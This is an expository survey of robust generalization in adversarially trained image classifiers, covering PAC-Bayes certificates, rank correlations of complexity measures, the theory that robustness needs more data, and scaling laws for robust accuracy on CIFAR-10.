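Unlike the networks whose gap needs explaining, the certified classifier has random weights, votes over noisy copies, and has a guarantee for l2 attacks. With noise of 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the largest radius it can certify is 1.60, so it cannot certify any image against the usual CIFAR-10 attack, which can reach 1.74. The difference may be larger because Mustafa and colleagues standardized the images. If they measured $R$ after doing so, a radius of 1 is only about 0.25 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1.

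They also learned the starting distribution from data. On CIFAR-10, they used 70% of the training images to find its centre and the other 30%, or 15,000 images, for the second stage of training and the bound. On MNIST, they split the images in half. This is valid because $Q_0$ only has to be independent of the images in the bound. With a starting distribution chosen without data, the CIFAR-10 network did no better than random guessing.

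### The train-test split objection

In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) decline to use learned starting distributions. They argue that on CIFAR-10 the approach becomes "equivalent to a train-test split pipeline", but more complicated. They cite ordinary certificates that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues computed in 2021, where the final distribution had hardly moved from the starting one and performed no better.

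A simpler alternative is to train on 35,000 images and test on the other 15,000. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) gives the standard bound for a network fixed before the test sample is drawn. The network's true error exceeds its observed error by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, which is 1.2 percentage points here. In the table above, the PAC-Bayes bound adds 1.8 points even if the second stage changes nothing. The second stage is worthwhile only if it lowers the robust loss by more than the divergence raises the bound.

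Several observations by Mustafa and colleagues suggest that the objection applies to their own CIFAR-10 certificate. They took the network design and the learned start from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. In early runs without dropout, the starting network often fit its training images almost perfectly, but the second stage stalled at about 50% error on its own training images, as if they were test images. When Mustafa and colleagues removed the penalty on the divergence, the second stage fit its images better, but the certificates became vacuous.

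They also found that the gap between training and test error was about the same for the network with 41 million weights as for the one with 4.8 million, and concluded that the divergence measures complexity better than the number of weights does. But the accuracy of a held-out test doesn't depend on network size either, so a bound that was effectively a held-out test would produce the same result. Certifying the starting distribution on the same 15,000 images would settle whether the bound is such a test, by showing how much the second stage contributes.

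Without a learned start, the bounds are much weaker. The best CIFAR-10 certificate of García-Pérez and colleagues bounds ordinary error at 73.8%, for a network of only 9,946 weights. A network with 315,722 weights had a bound of 75.8%. For larger networks the bounds were vacuous and the divergence was zero, meaning that training had not changed the distribution. On MNIST they reached a bound of 31.5%, so the method can certify some learning from a random start when the task is easy.

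### Certificates for ordinary adversarially trained networks

Ordinary adversarial training produces one fixed network that classifies images without added noise. Certifying it from its training images would require both an upper limit on its robust error on those images, which PGD cannot give, and an informative bound on the gap between that error and its robust error on new images. No certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to provide both for a network of the usual size.

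Some recent results avoid the first difficulty by simplifying the model. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) treats linear regression, where a formula gives the worst perturbation. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) keeps deep networks but randomizes both weights and inputs. Its bound again contains the product of spectral norms, and the paper uses the bound to design a training penalty. *S2O* (2026) studies standard adversarial training instead, and also uses a PAC-Bayes bound to guide it.

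Other bounds rely on held-out data. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) start from a smoothed ImageNet classifier that needs 2,000 evaluations per image. They replace the certification step with a check that needs one evaluation, and tune it on a separate calibration set. On average over future images, the check approves at most 5% whose predicted label an attacker has changed. At a radius of 0.14, it approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The guarantee covers changes to the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right.

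*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) comes closest to certifying networks as people use them, though only for ordinary error. It reports informative bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million weights, including a bound of 0.3 for one with a validation error of 0.2. But its theorem cannot be right as stated. The theorem allows the network to depend on the training images in any way, while the terms added to the training error depend only on how those images are spread over regions of the input space. A lookup table that is right on every training image and wrong on everything else would therefore also get a bound of 0.3 or less, even though its true error is near 1.

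### Whether a certificate explains anything

A valid certificate may not explain why a network generalizes. For example, testing a network on 15,000 new images gives a reliable figure for its error but doesn't explain why the error is low or high. The PAC-Bayes theorem could explain more, because the divergence depends on what training did. If a network ends up close to a starting distribution chosen without data, its training images needed to determine only a little about the weights, which is a reason for it to do well on new images. Researchers have used many ordinary networks to test a related idea, that networks generalize when their loss is flat around the trained weights.

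With a learned start, this explanation covers only the second stage. The CIFAR-10 network learns to recognize ships and trucks almost entirely from the first 35,000 images, and the theorem does not explain why what it learns from them also works on the other 15,000. García-Pérez and colleagues, who work on these bounds, think it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its present form will show why deep learning is so effective. They attribute this to the divergence term, which grows with the number of weights even when far fewer dimensions would suffice.

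The networks for which the PAC-Bayes certificate gives a usable number also lack the feature that most needs explaining, a wider gap between training and test after adversarial training. Mustafa and colleagues expected adversarial training to widen this gap, but it made their networks more robust and left the gap almost unchanged. In Xiao and colleagues' fixed, unsmoothed VGG-19 networks, by contrast, the robust gap after adversarial training was more than five times the ordinary gap after ordinary training.

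## Whether complexity measures rank 1,344 trained networks correctly

Even a vacuous bound can rank networks correctly, but checking this takes many networks, because almost any quantity can order a handful correctly by luck. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each one's robust generalization gap with 17 complexity measures, which are numbers computed from a network's weights and training images. Some measures, such as weight norms, come from bounds like those in the previous sections, and others come from experience with training.

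The networks differ in eight training choices. Four are the design (a ResNet-18 or one of two larger wide residual networks), the training method (ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES or a related method called MART), the number of attack steps (1 or 10), and the batch size (four values). The other four are yes-or-no choices: perturbing the weights during training, cropping and flipping the images, adding extra training images, and stopping early. Ordinary training uses no attacks, so the number of steps doesn't apply to it, and it accounts for 192 of the 1,344 networks. Like the ordinary VGG-19 network, these 192 usually misclassify every attacked image and so have a robust gap of about zero.

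Kim and colleagues measured the gaps with a ten-step PGD attack and found values from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none did so on more than 65% of test images. Running AutoAttack on all 1,344 networks would have taken at least a year on six processors. Across 30 public networks, the gaps measured with AutoAttack rose almost linearly with those measured with PGD, with two exceptions.

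### The overall ranking

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the number of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose three networks have gaps of 10, 30 and 50 points and path norms of 2, 5 and 4. The path norm correctly ranks the first network below the other two but reverses those two, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A perfect ranking gives a τ of 1, a reversed ranking gives −1, and a random ranking gives about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the correct order is (1 + τ)/2.

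Several of the measures need a definition:

- **Path norm:** square every weight, feed the network an image made of ones, and add up the outputs.
- **Sharpness:** the rise in loss under the worst small change to the weights.
- **PAC-Bayes flatness:** 1 divided by the amount of random noise in the weights that raises the training error by ten percentage points. Despite the name, a high value means that the network tolerates little noise.
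- **Probability margin:** the probability of the correct label minus that of the strongest wrong label, averaged over the training images.
- **Input gradient:** how fast the loss changes as the pixel values change.

The last column of the table compares only networks with nearly the same loss on attacked training images.

| Measure | τ with robust gap | τ with robust test accuracy | τ with robust gap, similar training loss |
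|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Sharpness | −0.07 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.19 |
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | −0.42 | −0.17 | −0.35 |

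The probability margin correctly orders about 90% of pairs of networks by generalization gap. The path norm orders 68% of pairs correctly, and the product of Frobenius norms 59%. The product of spectral norms, which appears in the PAC-Bayes bound of Xiao, Sun and Luo, orders fewer than half correctly.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 networks trained without attacks. The bound based on spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the ordinary generalization gap. Measures of sharpness did best, but they also fail under adversarial training.

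### Why weight norms need a fixed design

A measure can have a high overall correlation just because it tracks one training choice. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that ranks networks by depth alone and orders those of equal depth at random. It would have had a τ of 0.36 on their networks. They therefore also computed τ within each small group of networks that differed in only one training choice, and averaged the results. The depth measure's average was only 0.11.

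When Kim and colleagues applied this method to the robust gap, the averages had very large standard deviations. For the path norm, with only the number of attack steps changing, the average was 0.38 and the standard deviation 0.92. They attribute the spread to the gap's sensitivity to training choices. In this case, though, the average alone determines the spread, because each group contains only two networks, one for each number of steps, and τ for two networks is either 1 or −1. An average of 0.38 means that the path norm ranked 69% of the pairs correctly, which gives a standard deviation of 0.92.

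Fixing one choice and letting the other seven vary gave steadier results. With the design fixed, τ for the product of Frobenius norms rose from 0.18 to 0.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. τ for the distance of the weights from their starting values rose from 0.18 to 0.32, while τ for the product of spectral norms reached only 0.03.

The design matters because every layer adds a factor to the product. On Kim and colleagues' logarithmic scale, the product of Frobenius norms runs from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from about 140 to 200 for the smaller of the two wide networks, so any such wide network has a larger product than any ResNet-18, whatever their gaps. A third of all pairs share a design. If τ is 0.37 for those pairs and 0.18 overall, it is only about 0.08 for pairs with different designs, which means that the product puts about 54% of them in the right order.

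This is a serious failure for the theory. The bound of Xiao and colleagues includes depth and the number of weights so that it can cover networks of any size, and it is far larger for the deeper designs. But the correlation between the number of weights and the gap was −0.03, so larger networks did not have systematically larger gaps.

### What the strongest correlations measure

The correlation of 0.79 for the probability margin has the wrong sign for a margin bound. Such bounds shrink as the margin grows, so networks with large margins on attacked training images should have small gaps, but they had large ones. (The bounds use the margin relative to the weight norms, so this is not a strict test of them.)

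The margin probably correlates with the gap because it measures how well the network fits its training data. Suppose three networks correctly label 60%, 80% and 100% of attacked training images, and 50%, 52% and 48% of attacked test images. The gaps between their training and test accuracy are 10, 28 and 52 points. Training accuracy ranks these gaps perfectly, but it doesn't identify the second network as the most robust. A large margin on attacked training images is another sign of a good fit, as is a low loss on them. The loss has a τ of −0.78 with the gap, so networks with a lower loss tend to have a larger gap.

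To remove this effect, Kim and colleagues grouped the networks by their loss on attacked training images, in steps of 0.1, and computed τ within each group. For the probability margin, τ fell from 0.79 to 0.13.

The rank correlation τ for PAC-Bayes flatness fell from 0.59 to −0.19. Much of the measure's overall score comes from separating robust networks from non-robust ones. An ordinary network already gets every attacked image wrong, so noise in its weights cannot raise its error. It therefore counts as extremely flat, and its generalization gap is also about zero. Including ordinary networks improves the correlation but provides no information about differences among adversarially trained ones. Among networks with an attacked training loss of at most 1.5 (guessing evenly among ten classes gives 2.3), τ was 0.26.

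The input gradient's correlation with the gap held up best, with a τ of −0.42 overall and −0.35 within the groups. Networks whose loss changed faster with the pixel values had smaller gaps, which is surprising because an attacker exploits this steepness. Fit may again be part of the reason, because the loss becomes flat around images that a network labels very confidently. But the loss on unaltered training images had a τ of only 0.03 within the groups, so fit is probably not the whole reason. Gao and Wang's bound also grows as the smallest gradient shrinks, though the match may be a coincidence.

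*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) avoids the problem of fit differently, by training each network to the same low loss and discarding any that did not reach it. Across 1,152 networks, its new sharpness measure correlated more strongly with the ordinary generalization gap than older ones did. The same approach is difficult for the robust gap because TRADES and MART minimize different losses from standard adversarial training. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also presents a measure that correlates strongly with the ordinary gap, but its plots use whichever setting of a free parameter gives the highest correlation, which makes the measure look better than it is.

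### Robust accuracy on test images

A small gap is of little use if the network is not robust, and most of the measures correlate more weakly with robust test accuracy than with the gap. For the path norm, τ is 0.35 for the gap but 0.02 for robust test accuracy. For the probability margin, the best predictor of a large gap, τ is still 0.60 for robust test accuracy, so a larger predicted gap tends to go with higher robust accuracy. Choosing the network with the smallest gap predicted by this measure would therefore tend to select one with low robust accuracy. This is partly because the ordinary networks have a gap and a robust test accuracy of about zero.

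Kim and colleagues fitted linear formulas to the networks whose training loss on attacked images was at most 1.5. Formulas combining that loss with one other measure explained 86% to 91% of the variance in the gap, but only 4% to 48% of the variance in robust test accuracy. Adding a measure cannot lower the percentage explained, so the training loss alone explains at most 4% of the variance in robust test accuracy. The 48% came from adding PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked images, and it is the best result here for a measure based on theory.

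Combining measures also improved predictions of the gap. On networks left out of the fitting, the attacked training loss alone had a τ of 0.72. Adding the input gradient and PAC-Bayes flatness raised it to 0.81.

A further check applied the measures to more than 100 public networks from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Probability margins and input gradients still correlated with the gap. The path norm had a τ of only 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100, rising to 0.24 and 0.55 among networks of the same design.

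### How far weight norms track the gap

Xiao and colleagues concluded from 88 VGG networks that the weight norm is a crucial factor in the robust generalization gap. The larger study gives this some support. Among networks of the same design whose training loss under attack was at most 1.5, the product of Frobenius norms ordered about 74% of pairs correctly (τ = 0.47). This tendency is real but leaves many differences between networks unexplained. The VGG networks also came from one family, and most fit their training images completely, so they lacked much of the variety that weakens the pattern elsewhere.

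Boundary thickness measures how gradually a network's answer changes along the line from an image to an altered version that fools it. Its inventors compared only networks from standard adversarial training and found that those with thicker boundaries had smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues also found a strong correlation among such networks, but almost none across all their training methods (τ = −0.02).

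One possible weakness of norms is that they ignore how precisely training had to set the weights. In *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, Xu and Zhang (2024) combine both properties in one number:

$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\ \mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}.$$

Here $W_k$ contains the weights of layer $k$, and $\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$ is the total curvature of the attacked training loss with respect to them. The formula comes from a PAC-Bayes bound that adds random noise of variance $\sigma_k^2$ to the weights of each layer. More noise shrinks the divergence term, $\|W_k\|_F^2/(2\lambda\sigma_k^2)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant in the bound, but raises the training loss by up to $\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)\,\sigma_k^2$. The sum of these two terms is smallest when they are equal, and this minimum is proportional to the layer's term in the index.

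The index does not depend on how a network divides its scale between layers, whereas a single layer's norm does. In a plain ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output unchanged. The doubled layer's squared norm rises fourfold and its curvature falls fourfold, so its term in the index stays the same.

The derivation leaves out the difference between the fixed network's error on new images and the average error of its noisy copies. Xu and Zhang argue that this difference rises and falls with the terms they keep, but without it the index does not bound a fixed network's generalization gap.

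The main evidence linking the index to the gap is a set of training curves. When a ResNet-18 was trained adversarially for 200 epochs (passes through the data), the two followed similar trends on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is much weaker evidence than a ranking of many networks, because any two quantities that rise late in training will appear to move together.

They also adjusted the learning rate during training whenever the index passed a threshold. Final robust accuracy was 52.98%, compared with 46.35% under a standard schedule. However, thresholds from 10 to 100 gave similar results, and a cyclic schedule that ignored the index reached 50.85%. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the learning rates rather than the index.

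### Measures that change when the error hardly does

A measure that captures why networks generalize should stay roughly constant when a change in training barely affects the test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures do not. They trained a ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST images without attacks. With ordinary gradient descent, the test error was 2.2% and the path norm was 2,980. With Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight, the error was 1.6% and the path norm was 0.173, about 17,000 times smaller.

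That is an extreme case. To get a typical figure, Zhang and Louis compared runs with the same design and dataset whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. Between two such runs, the path norm typically differed by a factor of about 3 and the product of Frobenius norms by a factor of about $10^{20}$. A measure must be stable across such runs to explain test error, but stability is far from sufficient. The number of weights, for example, did not differ at all, and that does not make it a better explanation.

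One objection is that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer influences which classifier training finds. Zhang and Louis agree, as long as the measure changes when the predictions change. They recommend measures based on the function a network computes, and show that one such PAC-Bayes bound correctly ranks datasets by difficulty. But like the VC dimension, that bound cannot rank networks of the same design trained on the same images, because it depends only on the design and the data.

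### From correlation to cause

Weight norms and the generalization gap could also be correlated because a training choice, such as the amount of weight decay, affects each of them separately. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues test whether a measure and the gap still vary together once the training choices are known.

If large weights widen the gap by allowing a network to fit attacked training images, comparing only networks that fit their training data equally well hides part of a real effect. The τ of 0.11 for Frobenius norms within the loss groups may therefore understate how strongly the norms are related to the gap, especially as those groups mix designs, while the τ of 0.47 may overstate it because it still includes differences in fit.

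The most direct way to test a complexity measure is to change its value while holding everything else fixed. Many modern networks contain normalization layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. Zhang and Louis prove that if a network's outputs don't depend on the scale of its weights, raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay to match produces exactly the same function at every training step, but with ever larger weights. In their MNIST experiments, path norms and several PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed.

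In such networks, the raw size of the weights cannot cause the gap. Kim and colleagues had partly allowed for this by merging normalization layers into the neighbouring layers before computing the path norm and the products of norms. The resulting norms no longer depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights, so they could still be a cause of the gap.

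## The prediction that robustness needs more data

Researchers who use complexity measures look for the cause of the robust generalization gap in the trained network, whereas Schmidt and colleagues looked for it in the data. Their theorem about two Gaussian clusters of points suggests that robust networks need more training data. Practitioners have acted on this idea more than on any other in robust learning theory. Since 2019, nearly every record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has come from a network trained on additional images.

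### One example for accuracy, several for robustness

The two clouds lie in $d$ dimensions, with examples of class +1 around a centre $\theta$ and those of class −1 around $-\theta$. Suppose every coordinate of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, $d$ is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and the noise added to each coordinate has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4.5. The noise in any one coordinate is much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine many coordinates.

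A very simple learner takes one training example $x$ with label $y$ and uses $yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier. Its score on a new example of class +1 is a sum of 3,072 products. The signal adds $d$, or 3,072, to this sum. The noise comes mainly from multiplying the two examples' noise together, and it typically shifts the sum by about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, or 1,100, in either direction. The score is therefore negative, and the classifier wrong, only about 0.4% of the time. Because the signal grows as $d$ and the noise mainly as $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, one example is still enough in higher dimensions if $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

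An attacker who can change each coordinate by $\epsilon$ can lower a linear classifier's score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights. If the learner knew $\theta$ exactly, that sum would be 3,072. Weights estimated from a single example are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 11,300, so an attack of size 0.27 is enough to cancel the whole signal. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt n$, so a larger attack is needed to cancel the signal.

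| Training examples | Error without attack | Robust error, $\epsilon=0.25$ | Robust error, $\epsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 42% | 99% |
| 4 | near 0 | 0.6% | 47% |
| 12 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.6% |

The noise in the weights adds about $0.8\,\epsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$ to the attacker's effect on the score. For this addition to stay well below the signal $d$, $n$ must be larger than some multiple of $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ may be as large as a multiple of $\sqrt d$, the number of examples needed grows as $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant multiple of this number is enough for a robust error of 1% when $\epsilon$ is at most 1/4.

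### Why no other learner can do much better

The lower bound covers every learner, including deep networks. To prove it, Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of $\theta$ at random from a standard normal distribution.

1. After seeing $n$ examples, the learner has a best estimate $\bar z$ of the centre. As far as it can tell, new examples of class +1 are spread evenly around $\bar z$ and those of class −1 around $-\bar z$.
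2. Suppose no coordinate of $\bar z$ is larger than $\epsilon$. The attacker can then subtract $\bar z$ from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1.
3. Both classes are now spread around zero in exactly the same way, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.
4. With few examples the estimate is cautious and its coordinates are small. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$.

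The expected robust error is therefore at least

$$\frac12\,\Pr\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\ \max_i|v_i|\le\epsilon\Big],$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_d$ are independent standard normal variables. The largest of them grows only like $\sqrt{\log d}$, so the bound stays near one half until $n$ reaches the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. Apart from the logarithm this matches what the simple averaging learner needs. The attacker also uses only one change per class, the same for every example and every learner. This resembles what researchers see in real networks, where an image altered to fool one network often fools others.

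The lower bound is very weak at the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, which is 3,072. With $\sigma=4.5$ and one training example, the square root is 0.217, and the largest of 3,072 normal variables is typically 3.7. Their product is 0.8, so the bound is about 25% at $\epsilon=0.8$. At $\epsilon=0.5$ it is practically zero, although the averaging learner needs about 12 examples there. With two training examples, the bound is practically zero even at $\epsilon=0.8$. The theorem describes how the number of examples required grows with dimension, and 3,072 dimensions are too few for that growth to show.

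There is also no direct way to place the usual attack size of 8/255 on this scale. The model's unit is half the distance between the two class averages in one coordinate, and the model assumes that each class is a round cloud of points around its average. Photographs of ships, for example, are not distributed that way.

### A distribution in which one nonlinear step is enough

In Schmidt and colleagues' second distribution, each coordinate is +1 or −1, so rounding undoes the attacker's changes. Suppose each coordinate matches a fixed template for its class 61% of the time, and the other class's template is the opposite. Two examples of the same class then agree in about 1,610 of 3,072 coordinates, and two examples of different classes agree in about 1,462. The standard deviation of each count is about 28, so comparing a new example with a single training example gives the right class more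 than 99% of the time.

A linear classifier built from that one example has an average score of 0.048 per coordinate, and an attack of size 0.05 cancels it. More data helps a linear classifier only up to a point, because even perfect knowledge of the template gives a score of only 0.22 per coordinate, which an attack of size 0.22 cancels. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is then enough for robust accuracy too.

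On MNIST, a fixed layer that rounds the pixels gave nearly the best known robustness at $\epsilon=0.1$ with no other change to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no significant difference. Some other, undiscovered nonlinear step may still have the same effect on photographs. Schmidt and colleagues add that their bound might also not apply if real classes are less noisy than the clouds, or if the learner starts with correct assumptions about images.

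### Robust accuracy on subsets of real datasets

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the effect in images by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. For every subset and attack strength, they kept the best result over several network sizes and training budgets, to measure the difficulty of the data rather than the quality of one network. SVHN was the most useful dataset because it has more than 600,000 training images.

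They report that reaching a given accuracy takes far more images under attack than without one. It could not have taken fewer, because robust accuracy is never higher than ordinary accuracy. The SVHN curves are better evidence because their result was not guaranteed. Ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller sample size than robust accuracy did.

Schmidt and colleagues did not test whether the data requirement grows as $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. They did not vary the image dimension or the attack strength in a way that would reveal this rate, and they fitted no curve to their results.

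### Unlabelled photographs

In the model with two clouds, most of the extra examples don't need labels. A classifier based on one labelled example is right 99.6% of the time, so the learner can use it to label further examples and average those as if the labels were correct. The few wrong labels hardly affect the average. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states a similar theorem, that on the order of $\sqrt d$ unlabelled examples close the gap between ordinary and robust learning. The theorem assumes a noise level of at most $d^{1/4}/32$, which is 0.23 for 3,072 dimensions. One labelled example is already enough for robustness at that noise level, so this result too is about how the number of examples needed grows in very high dimensions.

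Yair Carmon and colleagues tried the method on photographs in 2019. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar pictures from a larger collection, and then trained a new network adversarially on both sets. RobustBench lists the new network's accuracy under AutoAttack as 59.53%. They built on the TRADES training method, which had reached 53.08% with a slightly larger network and without the additional pictures.

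That comparison involves two different designs. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues provided a cleaner comparison by training the same large design, a wide residual network called WideResNet-70-16, with and without additional photographs. Robust accuracy was 57.14% without them and 65.87% with them.

### Generated images

Later work replaced the additional photographs with artificial ones. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. After training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, it can produce any number of new ones. RobustBench has several entries for the same WideResNet-70-16 design.

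| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.14% |
| Additional photographs | 2020 | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated by a better model | 2023 | 70.69% |

Training methods also improved between these entries, so the images don't deserve all the credit. In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, held the method fixed. They trained one network design for the same number of steps on different mixtures of real and generated images, and tested it with a forty-step PGD attack. (A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to each other.)

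| Share of generated images in training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The 17-point gain may be somewhat overstated, because Wu and colleagues did not stop any run early, and robust accuracy tends to fall late in training when the same 50,000 images are reused many times. Still, most of the gain is probably real. The network trained on generated images alone did almost as well as the best mixture.

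These results support the advice to use more images, but they count against the theorem as an explanation of the gap. The lower bound applies to *any* procedure that turns $n$ examples into a classifier. That includes training a diffusion model on 50,000 photographs, generating 50 million images and training a network on them, because the procedure still starts from 50,000 examples. If those examples had contained too little information for a robust accuracy above 57%, no number of generated images could have raised it to 71%. So a large part of the shortfall came from how earlier methods used the photographs. Additional real photographs do add information, so Carmon and colleagues' result is consistent with the theorem.

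How generated images help is less clear. Most researchers credit their realism. With the smaller WideResNet-28-10 design, 1 million images from the better model of 2023 gave 63.35%, almost the same as 100 million images from an older model (63.38%). Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that realism is the essential factor and point out that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

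Their own experiments indicate that a diffusion model can improve robustness in ways other than supplying generated images. They trained a classifier so that its internal representation of an attacked image resembled the diffusion model's representation of the same image. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71% without any generated images. When the classifier instead imitated a network trained to label noisy images, robust accuracy was lower than without imitation. The diffusion model's benefit fits Schmidt and colleagues' remark that a learner could get around the bound with correct prior information about images, although the diffusion model gets its information from the same photographs.

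The gains extend to larger images. Huang and colleagues added 4 million generated images to the ImageNet training data. Robust accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255 rose from 49.40% to 54.34% for one network design and from 51.62% to 54.88% for another. Both networks had learned from a great many other images before adversarial training began.

### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, gives the most thorough scaling law for adversarial training. They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, showing each network each of its training images essentially once.

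The images came from seven versions of three generators. Bartoldson and colleagues measured their quality by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. The worst generator had an FID of 35.54 and the best 1.65. For a network with $N$ weights trained on $D$ images, their formula for the loss on attacked test images is

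$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks with more weights, the second with more images, and the last only with better images. Robust accuracy under a forty-step PGD attack is roughly $1.2575-0.7496\,L$, and accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one percentage point lower. The table applies the formula to four cases.

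| Case | Weights | Images | FID | Robust accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run used for the fit | 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 71% |
| Best network trained afterwards | 366 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 74% |
| Unlimited size and data, best existing generator | no limit | no limit | 1.65 | 84% |
| Unlimited size and data, perfect images | no limit | no limit | 0 | 90% |

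The best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, so the formula predicted well slightly beyond the range of the fit. It also predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. A more demanding prediction was that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, used too much of its computing power on size and too little on data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing power to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

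Progress along this curve takes a lot of data and computation. Halving the second term takes about 20 times as many images. One step of adversarial training also takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, mostly because of the ten rounds of the attack. Training the best network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. According to the formula, reaching 80% accuracy with images of the same quality would take thousands of times as many, though rounding in the published constants makes this estimate rough. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

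The plateau near 90% is an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude, and it depends on the form of the equation. A second formula, which fits all seven sets of images at once, has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the plateau at 87%. People are also roughly 90% accurate on attacked images, which gives the plateau some independent support. The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations assumes no improvement in training methods or network designs, although both are improving.

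### The record in 2026

In April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first on RobustBench, with a score of 73.71%. None of the 98 robust networks then on the leaderboard dated from after 2024. One entry, which adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network, has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers it to 73.10%.

The highest published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 appears to be 74.97%, from a large vision transformer by Wu and colleagues that is not on the leaderboard. It used the same 50 million generated images as the 2023 record, so its success was not due to more data. The design reached 72.17% after the equivalent of 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10 and 74.97% after 10,000. Huang and colleagues' best network, a smaller transformer from 2026, reached 72.03%. Robust accuracy has therefore risen by little more than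 one point since 2024, after rising by about 14 points between 2019 and 2024.

### How the measured rate compares with the theorem

Robust accuracy improved with more data in every experiment above, as the theorem predicts, but almost any theory of learning predicts that. The theorem's more specific prediction, that robust accuracy needs more data than ordinary accuracy, also agrees with the SVHN curves and with CIFAR-10, where fifty thousand photographs are enough for about 95% ordinary accuracy but robust accuracy was still rising after 100 million generated images.

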